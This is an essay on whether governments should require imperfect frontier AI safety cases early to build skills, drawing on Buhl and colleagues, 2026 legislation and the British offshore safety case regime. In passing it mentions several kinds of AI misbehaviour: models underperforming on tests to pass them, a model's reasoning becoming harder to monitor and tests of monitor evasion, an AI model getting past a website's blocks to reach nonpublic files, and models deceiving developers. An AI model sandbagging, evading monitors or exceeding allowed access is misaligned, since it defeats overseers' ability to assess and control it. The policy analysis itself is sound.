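# Requiring imperfect safety cases early to build the skills of AI regulators and developers

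## What a safety case is and where frontier AI law stands on it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough to use in a stated operating context. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and petrochemical works write safety cases, and so do some makers of self-driving cars. In the past few years researchers, governments and AI companies have taken up the idea for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, which only a handful of companies can afford to build. But nobody yet knows how to write a convincing safety case for a very capable model, and few officials have ever judged one. Some researchers want developers to start anyway, because they think companies and regulators will learn to write and judge safety cases only through practice. Critics reply that weak safety cases can mislead the people who rely on them, and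 that a weak first standard may become permanent.

The method is older than AI. Safety regulators once mainly prescribed designs. A plant or a train had to have certain features, and an operator who fitted them had complied. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s (the decisive one for the British offshore industry was the Piper Alpha fire of 1988), critics objected that such rules gave operators little reason to examine the safety of the whole system. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) recount this history in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, where they argue that AI developers should adopt the method too. They concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work. Most practitioners consider them effective, but that is fairly weak support, since practitioners rarely see what would have happened without one.

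### The four parts, and a small example

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into scope, objectives, argument and evidence. In the scope, the developer describes the system, who will have access to it and which safeguards are in place, and lists the changes that would require a new safety case. The objectives are the conditions the system must meet to count as safe enough. The argument breaks each objective down into smaller claims that, if all true, imply that the system meets the objective. The evidence consists of observable facts that bear on those claims, such as test results, expert judgements, mathematical models and records of how the company makes decisions. A safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to show otherwise.

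A safety case's objective can be very precise. In one example, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. No test of a chat model can measure a chance that small, and they expect early safety cases to use vaguer objectives, or proxies such as whether the model has some dangerous capability.

That proxy is the basis of the inability argument, which is that a model is safe enough because it lacks the capability to cause the harm in question. Suppose a company wants to open a chat model to anyone with a free account, and the worry is biological weapons. A much simplified inability argument might run as follows.

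| | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | Offered in this way, the model does not create an unacceptable risk of a mass-casualty biological attack. | The two subclaims together |
| Subclaim 1 | Only a model that can guide a novice through the hardest laboratory steps would raise that risk to an unacceptable level. | Threat models; interviews with biosecurity experts about where novices fail |
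| Subclaim 2 | This model cannot do so, and a year of better prompting and software tools will not change that. | Capability tests; a trial comparing novices with and without the model; attempts by outside testers to draw out the capability; a forecast of later gains |

A reviewer has to check whether the subclaims imply the top claim and whether the evidence supports the subclaims. Here the subclaims do imply the top claim, but the evidence does not support the first subclaim. The experts talked about novices, while the subclaim covers everyone with an account, including a trained microbiologist who is stuck on a single step. That gap would be easy to miss in a long report of test results, but writing down what the results are supposed to prove makes it much easier to see. This is most of what Buhl and colleagues mean when they call safety cases a tool for thinking. The evidence for the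 second subclaim also has a weakness, because a low score may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough. The model may also have performed below its ability, since a capable system might change its behaviour to pass.

Buhl and colleagues judged in 2024 that developers could already make reasonable inability arguments, which claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability. They expected these arguments to stop working once models gained such capabilities. A developer would then have to argue that outside controls would prevent the model from doing harm, that the model reliably does not cause harm although it could, or that other AI systems' assessments show it is safe. None of these arguments had well-established methods at the time. Developers therefore know how to write safety cases for less dangerous models but lack established methods for the kinds that will matter more later.

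### Who does what, and what a safety case is not

Usually the developer writes the safety case before a major decision such as a release, an independent party reviews it, and a board of directors or a regulator decides. Sometimes a regulator both reviews and decides. A company can also run the whole process internally, with one team writing, another reviewing and senior management deciding. In that case, more independent reviewers tend to know less about the models. An ethics board is further removed from the product than an internal safety team, but it has less time and less hands-on experience with the models. As one remedy, Buhl and colleagues mention having a third party write a "risk case" that argues against the safety case, so that the reviewer does not hear only from the side that wants to release.

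Good practice is to sketch the safety case while planning a training run, when it can still influence the design, and to revise it after release when something undermines it, such as a new way to get around the model's refusals.

Some of what AI companies already publish about safety resembles a safety case. A system card is a report that a developer issues alongside a model, describing the model and the tests it went through. Buhl and colleagues think system cards arguably make inability arguments already, but only implicitly, so readers have to work out for themselves whether the results show that the model is safe. A checklist is less like a safety case, because it records what the developer did, while a safety case has to address the outcome. A developer can follow every recommended practice and still end up with a dangerous model.

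A safety case most closely resembles a safety framework, which is a developer's company-wide policy for assessing and reducing severe risks from its models. Typically the company names some dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for each, and explains what extra protections it will add if a model crosses one. When Buhl and colleagues wrote, sixteen companies had promised to publish a framework and four had done so. A framework covers all of a company's frontier models, while a safety case covers one system. More importantly, a developer making a safety case has to defend its framework as well as show that it followed it, by explaining why a model below the thresholds is safe enough to release in the way the company has chosen.

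### How strongly a government can ask

Safety cases belong to goal-based regulation, in which the law sets the result a firm must achieve and lets the firm choose the means. The firm must then convince the regulator that those means are good enough, commonly by presenting a safety case.

In Britain, the goal is often to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which means a firm must keep adding protections until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the safety it would add. Regulators commonly apply this test to a middle band of risks. Above that band they treat the activity as unacceptable regardless of cost, and below it they require no further protections.

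Buhl and colleagues think the goal-based approach suits frontier AI because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules, most of the expertise is inside the companies, and those companies are few and rich enough to bear the cost. They also warn that outsiders would find it harder to check compliance than under detailed rules, since a safety case may be long, technical and partly secret, and the verdict depends on the reviewer's judgement. Another of their concerns is that a regulator that never has to work out for itself what adequate practice looks like may rely on the industry for information and develop less expertise of its own. If so, regulators won't necessarily learn from the safety cases they receive, and much will depend on what they do with them.

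It also depends on the regulator's powers. Under a filing requirement, the developer must submit a safety case, but the regulator cannot block the activity because of it. Buhl and colleagues suggest this as an interim measure that would show officials current safety practice and get them used to reviewing it. Under their proposal, officials would gain stronger powers only if evidence emerged that future models pose serious risk. Under advisory review, the regulator also comments on the safety case but still does not decide whether the activity may go ahead. Under an approval requirement, the activity may not start or continue until the regulator accepts the safety case. Nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail already have approval requirements.

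The harm a reviewer's mistake can do depends heavily on the reviewer's powers. If developers only have to file safety cases, an official who misjudges one learns the wrong lesson and may pass it on. If the official also has approval powers, the same mistake could release a dangerous model with the state's approval or hold back a harmless one. "Require safety cases now" therefore covers several proposals, and a person could consistently support requiring filing next year and approval only much later.

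### The law in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no jurisdiction appears to require a frontier AI safety case by name, though several have rules that come close. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting in California (SB 53), New York and Illinois. The European Union's Code of Practice comes closer, since it calls for signatories to justify why they accept the remaining risk of each model. Australia announced its own plan on 10 November 2026, after an OpenAI model researching public spending on medicines got round the blocks on a government website in June and reached nonpublic files. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026), frontier developers would have to maintain security controls throughout development and deployment,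 take responsibility for managing serious model risks, permit independent evaluations, report incidents quickly, publish safety and security frameworks, and keep up with changing standards. A new regulator could impose significant penalties, but the government has given no date for the legislation. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* also lists risk assessments among the measures. A company that did all this would have most of the material for a safety case, but nothing in the plan as announced would oblige it to use that material to argue that a particular model is safe enough.

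The United States has three federal proposals for regulating advanced AI, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make approval a condition of release. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and contains no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies and hold models to standards set by the government, although most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) reports that the act's outline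 also provides for mandatory safety frameworks and incident reporting. It quotes the bill's Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, as saying that companies should be able to "show they've done their homework" before wide release, which is close to the idea behind a safety case. But as Hashim and colleagues describe the bills, the main check is testing by government staff under SAFE AI and by independent verification organisations under the other two. Congress is thus considering an approval requirement for models, but the regulator's decision would seem to rest more on test results than on a developer's argument.

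Lawmakers still have to decide whether to require safety cases before developers can write good ones and regulators can judge them. Even advocates of safety cases are ambivalent about this. Buhl and colleagues tell developers not to wait for better methods, because writing safety cases is probably essential to improving those methods. They also tell decision-makers not to rely on early safety cases, and they accept that regulators may want to wait until they can explain what they expect. But they also say that reviewers improve with practice, and a regulator that waits until it is competent may be delaying the practice it needs to become competent.

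## The argument for requiring imperfect safety cases now

Even if waiting costs a regulator the practice it needs, it takes several more assumptions to get from there to a legal requirement, and a critic can accept some of them and reject others. In full, the argument has five premises:

1. People learn to write and review safety cases mainly by practice.
2. Practice costs least while developers can still defend their models with simple arguments.
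3. Assurance capacity, meaning the people, methods, tools and procedures needed to write safety arguments or to judge them, takes longer to build than the warning a dangerous model will give.
4. A legal requirement produces practice that goodwill does not.
5. Developers and regulators can improve the early documents before much depends on them.

The conclusion is that governments should require safety cases now and accept poor ones at first. Premises 1 and 3 imply that waiting has significant drawbacks, premises 2 and 5 imply that starting now has few, and premise 4 explains why a law is needed.

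### Learning by doing

Learning by doing means gaining skill through repeated practice rather than through study or instruction beforehand. The idea entered the theory of economic growth with Arrow's *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing* (1962). Robert Solow and other economists had explained growth by technological progress that they assumed would happen as time passed. Arrow called such trend projections "basically a confession of ignorance", in a passage quoted by Geanakoplos in *Arrow's "Learning by Doing" and Complexity Economics*, and complained that they gave policymakers nothing to change. He wanted a theory in which progress depended on experience.

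Arrow cited a 1936 finding by the aeronautical engineer T. P. Wright that building the Nth airframe of a given kind took about bN^(−1/3) hours of labour, where b is the number of hours the first one took. By that formula, the eighth airframe takes half as much labour as the first, and the sixty-fourth takes a quarter as much. The date does not affect the result. A regulator that expects to be ready for safety cases in three years, without seeing any in the meantime, is making the kind of projection Arrow criticised, which assumes that improvement comes with time rather than practice.

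But an aircraft factory is a very good place to learn, because workers finish every airframe, somebody counts the hours, and a badly made part doesn't fit. Larrick and Feiler say in *Expertise in Decision Making* that experience produces expertise only when feedback is immediate and accurate, which requires a predictable task. According to Geanakoplos, Arrow concluded from a survey of learning theories that people learn by solving new problems, not by repeating old ones. Reviewing twenty nearly identical safety cases might therefore teach an official less than reviewing five that differ.

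Practice builds expert judgement only under two conditions, according to *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009). The environment must contain reliable cues to what is going on, and people must have enough opportunity to learn them. The two psychologists had expected to disagree, since Daniel Kahneman had studied how expert judgement fails and Gary Klein had studied fire commanders whose judgement was very good. Some nurses in neonatal intensive care can tell that an infant has a dangerous infection before the blood test comes back positive, because they have seen many sick infants and soon found out each time whether they were right. In contrast, the political experts whose long-range forecasts Philip Tetlock collected did no better than untrained newspaper readers, despite their education and experience.

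Someone who reviews safety cases for catastrophic risk is, in one respect, closer to the forecasters. Suppose a reviewer passes ten models, each with a one in ten thousand chance per year of causing a catastrophe. That is a thousand times the limit in the example from Buhl and colleagues, so all ten decisions were badly wrong. Yet after ten years, the chance that any catastrophe has happened is still only about 1%. A careless reviewer and an excellent one would almost certainly have the same record, and both would probably feel vindicated. Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy because it often comes from how coherent the information is rather than how good it is, and whoever writes a safety case tries hard to make it coherent.

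The strongest objection to premise 1 is that people may well learn mainly by practice, but only from practice that shows them their mistakes, and there are very few known outcomes for catastrophic risks. *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes how organisations turn a handful of events into an interpretation of history, and how the need to agree on an interpretation competes with the need to get it right. A developer and a regulator who review a near miss together could agree on what it meant and both be wrong.

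The objection has less force against a safety case's subclaims. Nobody can observe whether the yearly risk of a mass-casualty attack is below one in ten million, but some of the subclaims can be checked within months. If a developer says that a year of better prompting will not give the model some capability, anyone can check after a year. Similarly, Buhl and colleagues say that a developer that estimates how often the model will refuse harmful requests should track the actual rate after release. If developers have to report these results, reviewers can learn which kinds of evidence tend to be reliable. Requiring only a document at release would leave out the follow-up reports, which are the most instructive part.

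Even then the skill is likely to be patchy. Kahneman and Klein note that auditors can be expert with hard figures such as accounts receivable and much weaker on soft ones such as signs of fraud. Reviewers of safety cases would probably get good at spotting a subclaim that doesn't support the claim above it, or a test that the developer ran badly. There is less reason to think they would get good at the final judgement, that the remaining risk is tolerable. (Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, and reviewing a safety case is mostly slow and deliberate work. But no formula yields the verdict, so some intuition comes in at the end.)

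### Whether practice is still cheap

In 2024, practice with imperfect safety cases seemed to carry little risk. Developers could base their safety cases on inability arguments, which claim that a model is too weak to do much harm. As long as that claim was true, a clumsy argument or a careless review did little damage. Buhl and colleagues expected the stakes to be higher by the time developers needed other arguments.

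For at least one risk, that time has come. In September 2026 OpenAI rated its model GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, a level none of its earlier models had reached. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that in expert-led tests the model found previously unknown vulnerabilities in a browser and an operating system kernel, and built working exploits for them. In a safety case, OpenAI could no longer honestly argue that this model is unable to help with serious cyberattacks, so it would have to argue that its safeguards hold or that the model reliably behaves well.

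Some of the evidence for those arguments is also getting worse. One way to keep a capable model under control is to read the reasoning it writes before it acts, but InfoQ reports that OpenAI found this reasoning had become substantially harder to monitor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has nearly thirty pages on monitorability, including tests of whether the model can evade a monitor. A novice reviewer who started with this model would face some of the hardest material in the field.

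So premise 2, in its original form, no longer holds for the leading models, at least for cyberattacks. Officials could still practise on weaker models, or on risks for which a leading model remains below the threshold. But it is doubtful that this would help much with the harder arguments, and that was the main objection to premise 2 even before models crossed the thresholds. Young (1993), in *Invention and Bounded Learning by Doing*, criticises economists for assuming that experience keeps bringing improvements. He thinks that people can learn only so much from any given process, after which learning slows and may stop until somebody invents a new one. In his best example, Europeans for millennia used a horse harness that choked the animal, and all that practice did not lead them to a better one. The Avars brought the better harness to Europe in the sixth century.

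If safety cases are like that, officials could become skilled at reviewing inability arguments and still not know how to judge whether a monitor will catch a model that is trying to evade it. The missing methods would have to come from research. But Young also allows that experience in one trade can help in another, and mentions clockmakers, whose knowledge of gears was useful in building early industrial machinery. Reviewers who learn on simple safety cases to ask who checked the evidence and what the case leaves out of its scope can ask the same about harder ones. It seems reasonable to expect that their reviewing habits will carry over but most of their technical judgement will not.

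Only a weaker version of premise 2 holds up. If capabilities keep growing, practice will be riskier next year than it is now, so a government that intends to start at all should start soon. This doesn't show that the risk of starting now is low. It also changes what reviewers should practise on. If Arrow was right that new problems teach more than familiar ones, reviewers have the most to learn from the arguments that have become risky to get wrong. They would do best to practise on those arguments where their mistakes can't determine whether a system is released.

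### Warning, compulsion and first drafts

Premise 3 compares two lengths of time, and nobody has measured either. There is some evidence that capacity is short now. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses governments, companies, international bodies and academia together along six dimensions. It finds evaluation, verification and compliance among the weaker ones, and finds that incident reporting and emergency response lag behind and need targeted capacity building. These findings describe current capacity, but they are little help in estimating how many years it would take to catch up.

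A critic can also reply that governments can lengthen the warning they get. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) proposes that developers tell governments about a model before they train it. Evaluators who know when training will end can prepare their tests, and police and cybersecurity agencies can prepare too. Otherwise, governments may learn of a new model from a company's blog post and then scramble or overreact. Giving this notice takes much less work than making a safety case. If it gave governments enough time to prepare, there would be less need for rehearsal.

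Some proposals put notice first for this reason. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies begin by notifying the government of planned training runs. As models become more capable and the risks rise, the regulator might require a risk assessment, perhaps in the form of a safety case, before a run begins. Eventually, companies might need the regulator's approval for each run. This order makes sense if each stage lasts long enough for officials to learn what they need for the next, but anyone who accepts premise 3 will doubt that the stages will last that long. More warning is also of limited use to a regulator without staff trained to act on it, so notice seems better as a complement to practice than as a substitute for it.

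Premise 4 is about compelling developers to write safety cases. Writing one takes time from staff whom a developer would rather have working on the next model, and a company that delays a release to finish one may lose ground to a rival that doesn't write one. Voluntary efforts have still had some effect. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), twelve companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025, and these had informed binding rules in the EU, California and New York. But a company can publish a framework without arguing that a particular model is safe enough.

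However, a law can make developers produce a document much more easily than it can make them practice the skills involved. The same paper cites Jonas Schuett, who co-wrote *Safety cases for frontier AI*, as saying that the high cost of pausing development gives companies a strong incentive to comply superficially. He was writing about companies' own safety commitments, but the incentive would be no weaker under a statute. A developer could give the job to a compliance team or an outside consultant, and the engineers who train the model might learn nothing from it.

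The premise is more convincing for regulators than for developers. Developers can practise writing safety cases on their own, but regulators cannot review confidential safety cases unless companies send them, and a company that shares them voluntarily can stop whenever they become embarrassing. A requirement could therefore do a good deal to build regulators' skills, even if it did little to build developers' skills.

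Researchers do improve early drafts, which supports premise 5. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, 2026) takes existing safety case sketches, which are drafts that show the argument and mark the evidence still missing, and reworks them with methods from older safety-critical industries. It produces a case study on a model that might deceive its developers and that has capabilities relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Feakins wants to rethink the foundations of such safety cases, so the method was still open to revision in March 2026. However, nobody had to file those sketches and no release depended on them, which is probably partly why they were easy to revise. Once a regulator has accepted a certain kind of document several times, companies will have built procedures around it, and the first weak requirement may become the lasting standard. This entrenchment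 is the main objection to premise 5. A second objection is that much already depends on the documents, so a bad safety case for a model like GPT-6 Astra could do harm long before anyone revised it.

The premises are also less compatible than they look. Fast progress in AI strengthens the claim that there will be too little warning, but weakens the claims that practising on imperfect safety cases does little harm and that there is time to improve the first drafts. Slow progress has the opposite effects. The argument is strongest in the period when dangerous models are close enough to make waiting risky but far enough off that a poor safety case would do little harm. For cyberattacks, the leading models now seem to be near the end of that period or past it.

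### What Buhl and colleagues recommend

*Safety cases for frontier AI* is more cautious than the five-premise argument, though it is a natural source for anyone who wants to start using safety cases early. Its position differs for developers, regulators and other decision-makers.

Buhl and colleagues present the filing requirement as one option regulators could adopt, and liken it to an extension of reporting requirements that existed at the time. One benefit they see is that it would help officials write rules for models behind the frontier.

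Because the methods are immature, they tell developers to start work on safety cases but tell decision-makers not to rely on them "until methodologies are more robust". Regulators "may also want to delay using safety cases", but they should assume that any standards they set later will need updating.

They treat the lack of adequate safeguards for very dangerous models differently. Decision-makers can use safety cases before that problem is solved, because a sufficiently advanced model should stay undeployed until its developer can make an adequate case for it. This is in slight tension with the advice not to rely on safety cases yet. One way to reconcile the two is to give a failed safety case more weight than a successful one. If a developer cannot produce even a plausible argument, that is informative even though the methods are crude, whereas a plausible argument may only show that the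 reviewers didn't know what to look for.

Buhl and colleagues say a core lesson from other industries is that safety cases need a capable review body, and they warn against relying too much on safety cases until one exists. In the meantime, developers and regulators should consider setting up provisional bodies that at first mainly give advice or feedback and only later gain the power to make decisions.

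Their formal recommendations to governments are milder still. Governments should *encourage* companies to produce and share safety cases, for example by securing voluntary commitments, and in the longer term consider offering feedback. Governments should also consider using safety cases to check compliance with safety requirements, which is more likely to be appropriate once basic best practices exist and the regulator has the expertise to review the cases. They ask for the firmest commitment from developers, who should promise not to deploy future generations of models until a safety case has passed *internal* review.

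All this falls well short of a mandate with approval powers, which Buhl and colleagues treat as a possible later stage, once the methods and reviewers are ready. The five premises give a reason to let officials see safety cases and make mistakes with them, but not to require official approval now. An approval requirement would need the further premise that today's untrained reviewers already judge well enough to decide which models the public gets. An advocate could defend that premise by arguing that even a poor check is better than none, but the argument from learning by doing doesn't support it.

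### A break-even example

How likely would entrenchment have to be before it was better to wait? A small model helps to show what the answer depends on. *All the numbers in it are invented.*

Suppose that some years from now a developer submits a safety case for a dangerous model, and the safety case contains a fatal flaw. If the requirement began early and the practice did its work, the reviewer catches the flaw with probability 0.7. If the government waited, the reviewer has had less practice and catches it with probability 0.4. If the requirement began early but weak standards became entrenched, the probability is only 0.2. That is worse than waiting, because the reviewer has spent years learning to accept the wrong kind of document. Let p be the chance that an early requirement leads to entrenchment. The chance of catching the flaw after an early start is then

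0.7(1 − p) + 0.2p = 0.7 − 0.5p

and starting early is better than waiting when

0.7 − 0.5p > 0.4
0.3 > 0.5p
p < 0.6

If the chance of entrenchment is 0.3, for instance, an early start gives the reviewer a 0.55 chance of catching the flaw, against 0.4 after waiting. Successful practice adds 0.3 to the reviewer's chance, while entrenchment subtracts only 0.2. With these numbers, starting early is better as long as the chance of entrenchment is below 0.6, which is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss (0.3/0.5).

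Reviewers may learn less from practice than its advocates hope, because they so rarely find out whether they were right. Lowering the 0.7 to 0.5, with the other numbers unchanged, reduces the gain from practice to 0.1 and the break-even point to 0.1/0.3, or one third. An official who put the chance of entrenchment at 0.5 would have favoured an early start under the first set of numbers but would oppose it under the second. People who agree entirely about how regulation becomes entrenched may still disagree about when to begin, because they disagree about how much a reviewer can learn without known outcomes.

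The model counts only the flaws that reviewers catch, so it ignores the cost of writing safety cases and the harmless AI models that overcautious reviewers hold back. It treats the government's powers as given, although these determine whether a reviewer who catches a flaw can stop the release and how much harm reviewers' mistakes can do while they are still learning. It also assumes that a requirement introduced late cannot become entrenched, and that officials who wait learn nothing from other kinds of training in the meantime.

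Perhaps the most serious omission is timing. The 0.7 chance of catching the flaw applies to a reviewer who has had years of practice before the dangerous model arrives. If the model arrives next spring, a requirement passed this winter will have given the reviewer a few months and perhaps two or three safety cases to learn from, and the chance may be hardly better than if the government had waited.

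## What the first round of British offshore safety cases taught the regulator

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's national agency for workplace safety, took over offshore safety regulation in April 1991. It had until November 1995 to hire reviewers, work out how to judge a safety case and decide on more than two hundred of them. HSE recorded its progress, so there are figures on how a regulator learned this work under a legal requirement. Most of these figures come from HSE itself, which had good reason to want the scheme to look like a success.

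### Piper Alpha and a new division

On 6 July 1988 a crew on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, tried to restart a pump without knowing that the previous shift had removed its safety valve. The platform's permit system, which was meant to prevent this, had failed. An explosion followed, and the fire spread to the pipelines linking the platform to the shore and to neighbouring platforms. Smoke got into the accommodation block, where men had gathered and nobody organised an evacuation. The disaster killed 167 people.

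Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, published 106 recommendations in November 1990, and the government accepted them all. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety* (1994), the central one was that operators should have to write a safety case for every installation and get HSE's approval for it. Tony Barrell, who ran HSE's new Offshore Safety Division, explained the reason for requiring approval in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore*, written in 1992 while the rules were still in draft. Operators of hazardous plants on land already sent HSE reports, but those reports only had to contain certain information. An offshore safety case had to demonstrate that the arrangements for safe operation were adequate, and Barrell thought it inconsistent to demand a demonstration and then not judge it. Offshore safety cases therefore needed approval from the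 start, though installations could keep running during a transition period while HSE read their cases.

HSE did not have the staff for this. Only 18 HSE inspectors were working on risk assessment of major hazards in May 1991, according to a minister's answer in Hansard (1991), the official record of Parliament. The division opened with about 100 staff and inherited just 39 inspector posts from the Department of Energy. The jobs attracted 533 applicants in the first round of recruitment and 500 in the second before it had closed, according to a later answer in Hansard (1991). In the meantime, HSE lent the division ten people from its other branches, including three mines inspectors, a nuclear inspector and an agricultural inspector who managed the training.

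Hiring lagged behind applications. By January 1992 the division had made 39 job offers and 19 of those people had started (Hansard, 1992), which left it with 82 inspectors and 40 vacancies. By April it had 226 staff, including 108 inspectors, and Barrell aimed to have about 400 staff two years later. The government had promised to raise the division's budget from £13 million in 1990–91 to £35 million in 1994–95.

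This supports the claim that a legal requirement builds a regulator's skills, since a government would be unlikely to pay for so many reviewers if nobody had to submit safety cases. But the funding also came after 167 deaths, and a regulator given a similar duty before any disaster might receive safety cases without the staff to read them.

### From submission to acceptance

Before the law required safety cases, six projects volunteered trial ones, which gave HSE and the operators some practice. Shell offered Cormorant A, possibly the most complex platform in the British North Sea, because its manager reasoned that a safety case for that platform would serve as a model for all the others. Amerada Hess started its trial case in early 1991 and submitted it in January 1992.

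The regulations came into force on 31 May 1993. Operators had to submit a case for each existing installation to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) by 30 November 1993, and HSE then had two years to assess them. After 30 November 1995, it would be illegal to run an installation without an accepted case. *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (HSE, 1995) reports that all 216 cases arrived on time, though the Oil & Gas Journal reported that one arrived from Norway a day late. Barrell told the journal that some cases had pages or whole sections missing, and that some companies had submitted theirs without a representative's approval. He thought this carelessness might indicate how those companies ran the rest of their business.

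HSE began with 61 cases that it called exemplars, including at least one from each operator, partly to give its own staff practice on a range of types. On Arrow's view of learning, the variety was a good idea. Each case then went through the same steps:

1. A case manager took charge, and assessors looked for weaknesses.
2. An assessor with a concern normally discussed it informally with the operator first.
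3. If that did not settle the matter, HSE sent an issue note at one of four levels. The operator had to resolve a level 1 note before HSE could accept the case. A level 2 note raised something that might prevent acceptance. HSE used level 3 for enquiries and level 4 to confirm progress.
4. The operator answered with a clearer argument, more information or a change to the installation.
5. The case manager recommended acceptance or refusal, and the division's senior managers decided. HSE then wrote to both the company and the workforce's representatives.

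An operator who disagreed with a refusal could ask HSE's most senior officials to review it. By March 1995, no case had reached that stage.

HSE's assessments ran late. By the end of March 1995 it had completed 92 of the 118 it had planned, and had accepted 89 safety cases. Eight months later it had accepted 225 in total, according to *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* (Baily, 1996). Mike Baily was an HSE inspector who had worked on the assessments since 1993. These figures imply that HSE accepted between five and six cases a month in the sixteen months after the submission deadline, and seventeen a month in the next eight.

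That was probably partly a learning curve. But many of the later cases must have been well advanced by March, and HSE was approaching a deadline after which it would be illegal to run any platform whose safety case it had not accepted. Nobody seems to have measured whether HSE read the cases it accepted in October 1995 as carefully as those it accepted the year before.

### What came of the issue notes

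By the end of March 1995 HSE had sent 13 notes at level 1 and 575 at level 2, and operators had resolved all but 43 of them. HSE looked more closely at the notes for a limited number of cases. About 45% of these notes concerned engineering, 40% the analysis of hazards and risks, and 15% management systems. Only about 10% led to tangible safety improvements. About 45% led the operator to clarify its argument, and the remaining 45% were settled when the operator sent extra information.

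So nine in ten notes improved the document HSE received without making a platform safer. Some of the other changes were substantial, though. One operator replaced six mooring lines on a floating platform, and another agreed to protect the routes to its lifeboats from the heat of a fire. The larger changes cost from about £10,000 to £8 million.

Operators had also done much of the safety work before HSE began reviewing their safety cases. Shell had 29 cases to write, each 300 to 400 pages long, and expected to spend an average of about £20 million per installation on problems it found while writing them. HSE argued that companies looked this hard because they knew a regulator would check, and that this indirect effect might be larger than the effect of the notes. That is plausible, but HSE admitted it could not easily measure the indirect effect.

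The notes are ambiguous evidence that anyone was learning. The number of serious notes fell significantly after May 1994, which may mean that operators had learned to write better cases. But HSE had changed how it used the notes at about that time. It had also adopted a policy of discussing concerns before putting them in writing, so a problem that would have led to a level 2 note in 1993 might have led to a phone call in 1995. The number would also have fallen if reviewers had become more lenient.

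HSE's reviewers found the same gaps in case after case. The models and data for some risks, such as a ship hitting a platform, were questionable. Owners of drilling rigs did not know how much numerical risk analysis was enough, so industry bodies agreed to write guidance with HSE's advice. There were also no meaningful performance standards for fire and gas detectors, meaning that operators had not said in measurable terms how well the equipment had to work. A reviewer who read only one case would probably take such a gap for that company's mistake, because it takes dozens of cases to see that the whole industry has it.

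Operators also had to submit a separate safety case while designing a new installation. Some of the first thirteen came too late for HSE's comments to affect the project, partly because some projects were already well advanced when the rule took effect. But HSE also saw a lasting conflict between detail and timing, because a detailed case will almost always come late.

### What the companies learned

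HSE paid researchers at Aberdeen University to survey the industry, partly so that managers would speak frankly. Of 21 companies, nine said the regulations had directly influenced their systems for managing safety. Ten of the other twelve mainly credited the Cullen report. The two answers overlap, since Cullen had recommended the regulations and companies had started preparing for them early. A few managers gave more weight to the shock of the disaster, and for one company the regulations were a "happy coincidence".

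Most companies hired contractors for the numerical risk analysis, usually because they lacked the expertise or the staff. Baily adds that onshore project teams had generally managed the work on the cases and relied heavily on consultants, who left once HSE accepted them, and that offshore practice could then easily drift away from what the document described. A sceptic about compulsory safety cases would predict this. But the Aberdeen researchers also found that many companies had begun to bring the work back in-house. Their own specialists understood the business better and were still there to answer questions afterwards. Companies expected to do more of the analysis themselves when they resubmitted their cases, which they then had to do every three years. They might have learned much less from a single round.

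The workforce learned the least from the first round. Nearly a quarter of the 1,102 workers who answered a questionnaire thought a safety case was a set of instructions from HSE to the company, and more than a fifth thought HSE wrote it. Even so, 72% said the requirement for an accepted case made them more confident that someone was managing the risks.

### The 70% figure

The industry spent between £1.2 billion and £1.4 billion complying with the regulations up to the end of 1995, near the bottom of the range HSE had forecast. In return, the risk to the average worker fell by about 70%, according to the figure Baily and others quoted.

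HSE got this figure from 13 safety cases that contained enough numbers. It used the operators' own risk estimates to calculate the expected deaths per year on those installations before and after their planned improvements. The 70% fall, from 4 deaths a year to 1.19, was a prediction that assumed the operators would finish the work. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the fall. For the other ten installations together, HSE's figures imply a fall of roughly half, and on one small, normally unmanned platform the risk did not fall.

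HSE's staff acknowledged these limits in 1995 and warned that other pressures had probably contributed to the fall. A year later Baily wrote that HSE's evaluation had estimated that the regime "had reduced" risk by that amount, which presented a forecast as a result already achieved.

The starting figures are also rather high. The 13 installations had about 8% of the offshore workforce, so if the rest of the industry had been equally dangerous, about 50 people would have died each year, the equivalent of a Piper Alpha every three or four years. Either HSE's sample was far more dangerous than average or the operators had overestimated the initial risk. HSE had anticipated this objection, noting that many errors cancel out in a before-and-after comparison, but that is true only of errors that affect both figures equally. Operators had more reason to understate the second figure, because HSE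 would use it to decide whether the remaining risk was tolerable.

### What a refusal rate of zero shows

HSE accepted 225 cases for existing installations and refused none. This alone is almost no evidence of how good the reviewers were, because the process made refusal very unlikely. Barrell had promised that HSE would not reject a case until the operator had had a chance to resolve the issue notes, so even a very strict reviewer might never refuse one. Operators would either fix what they had to or give up.

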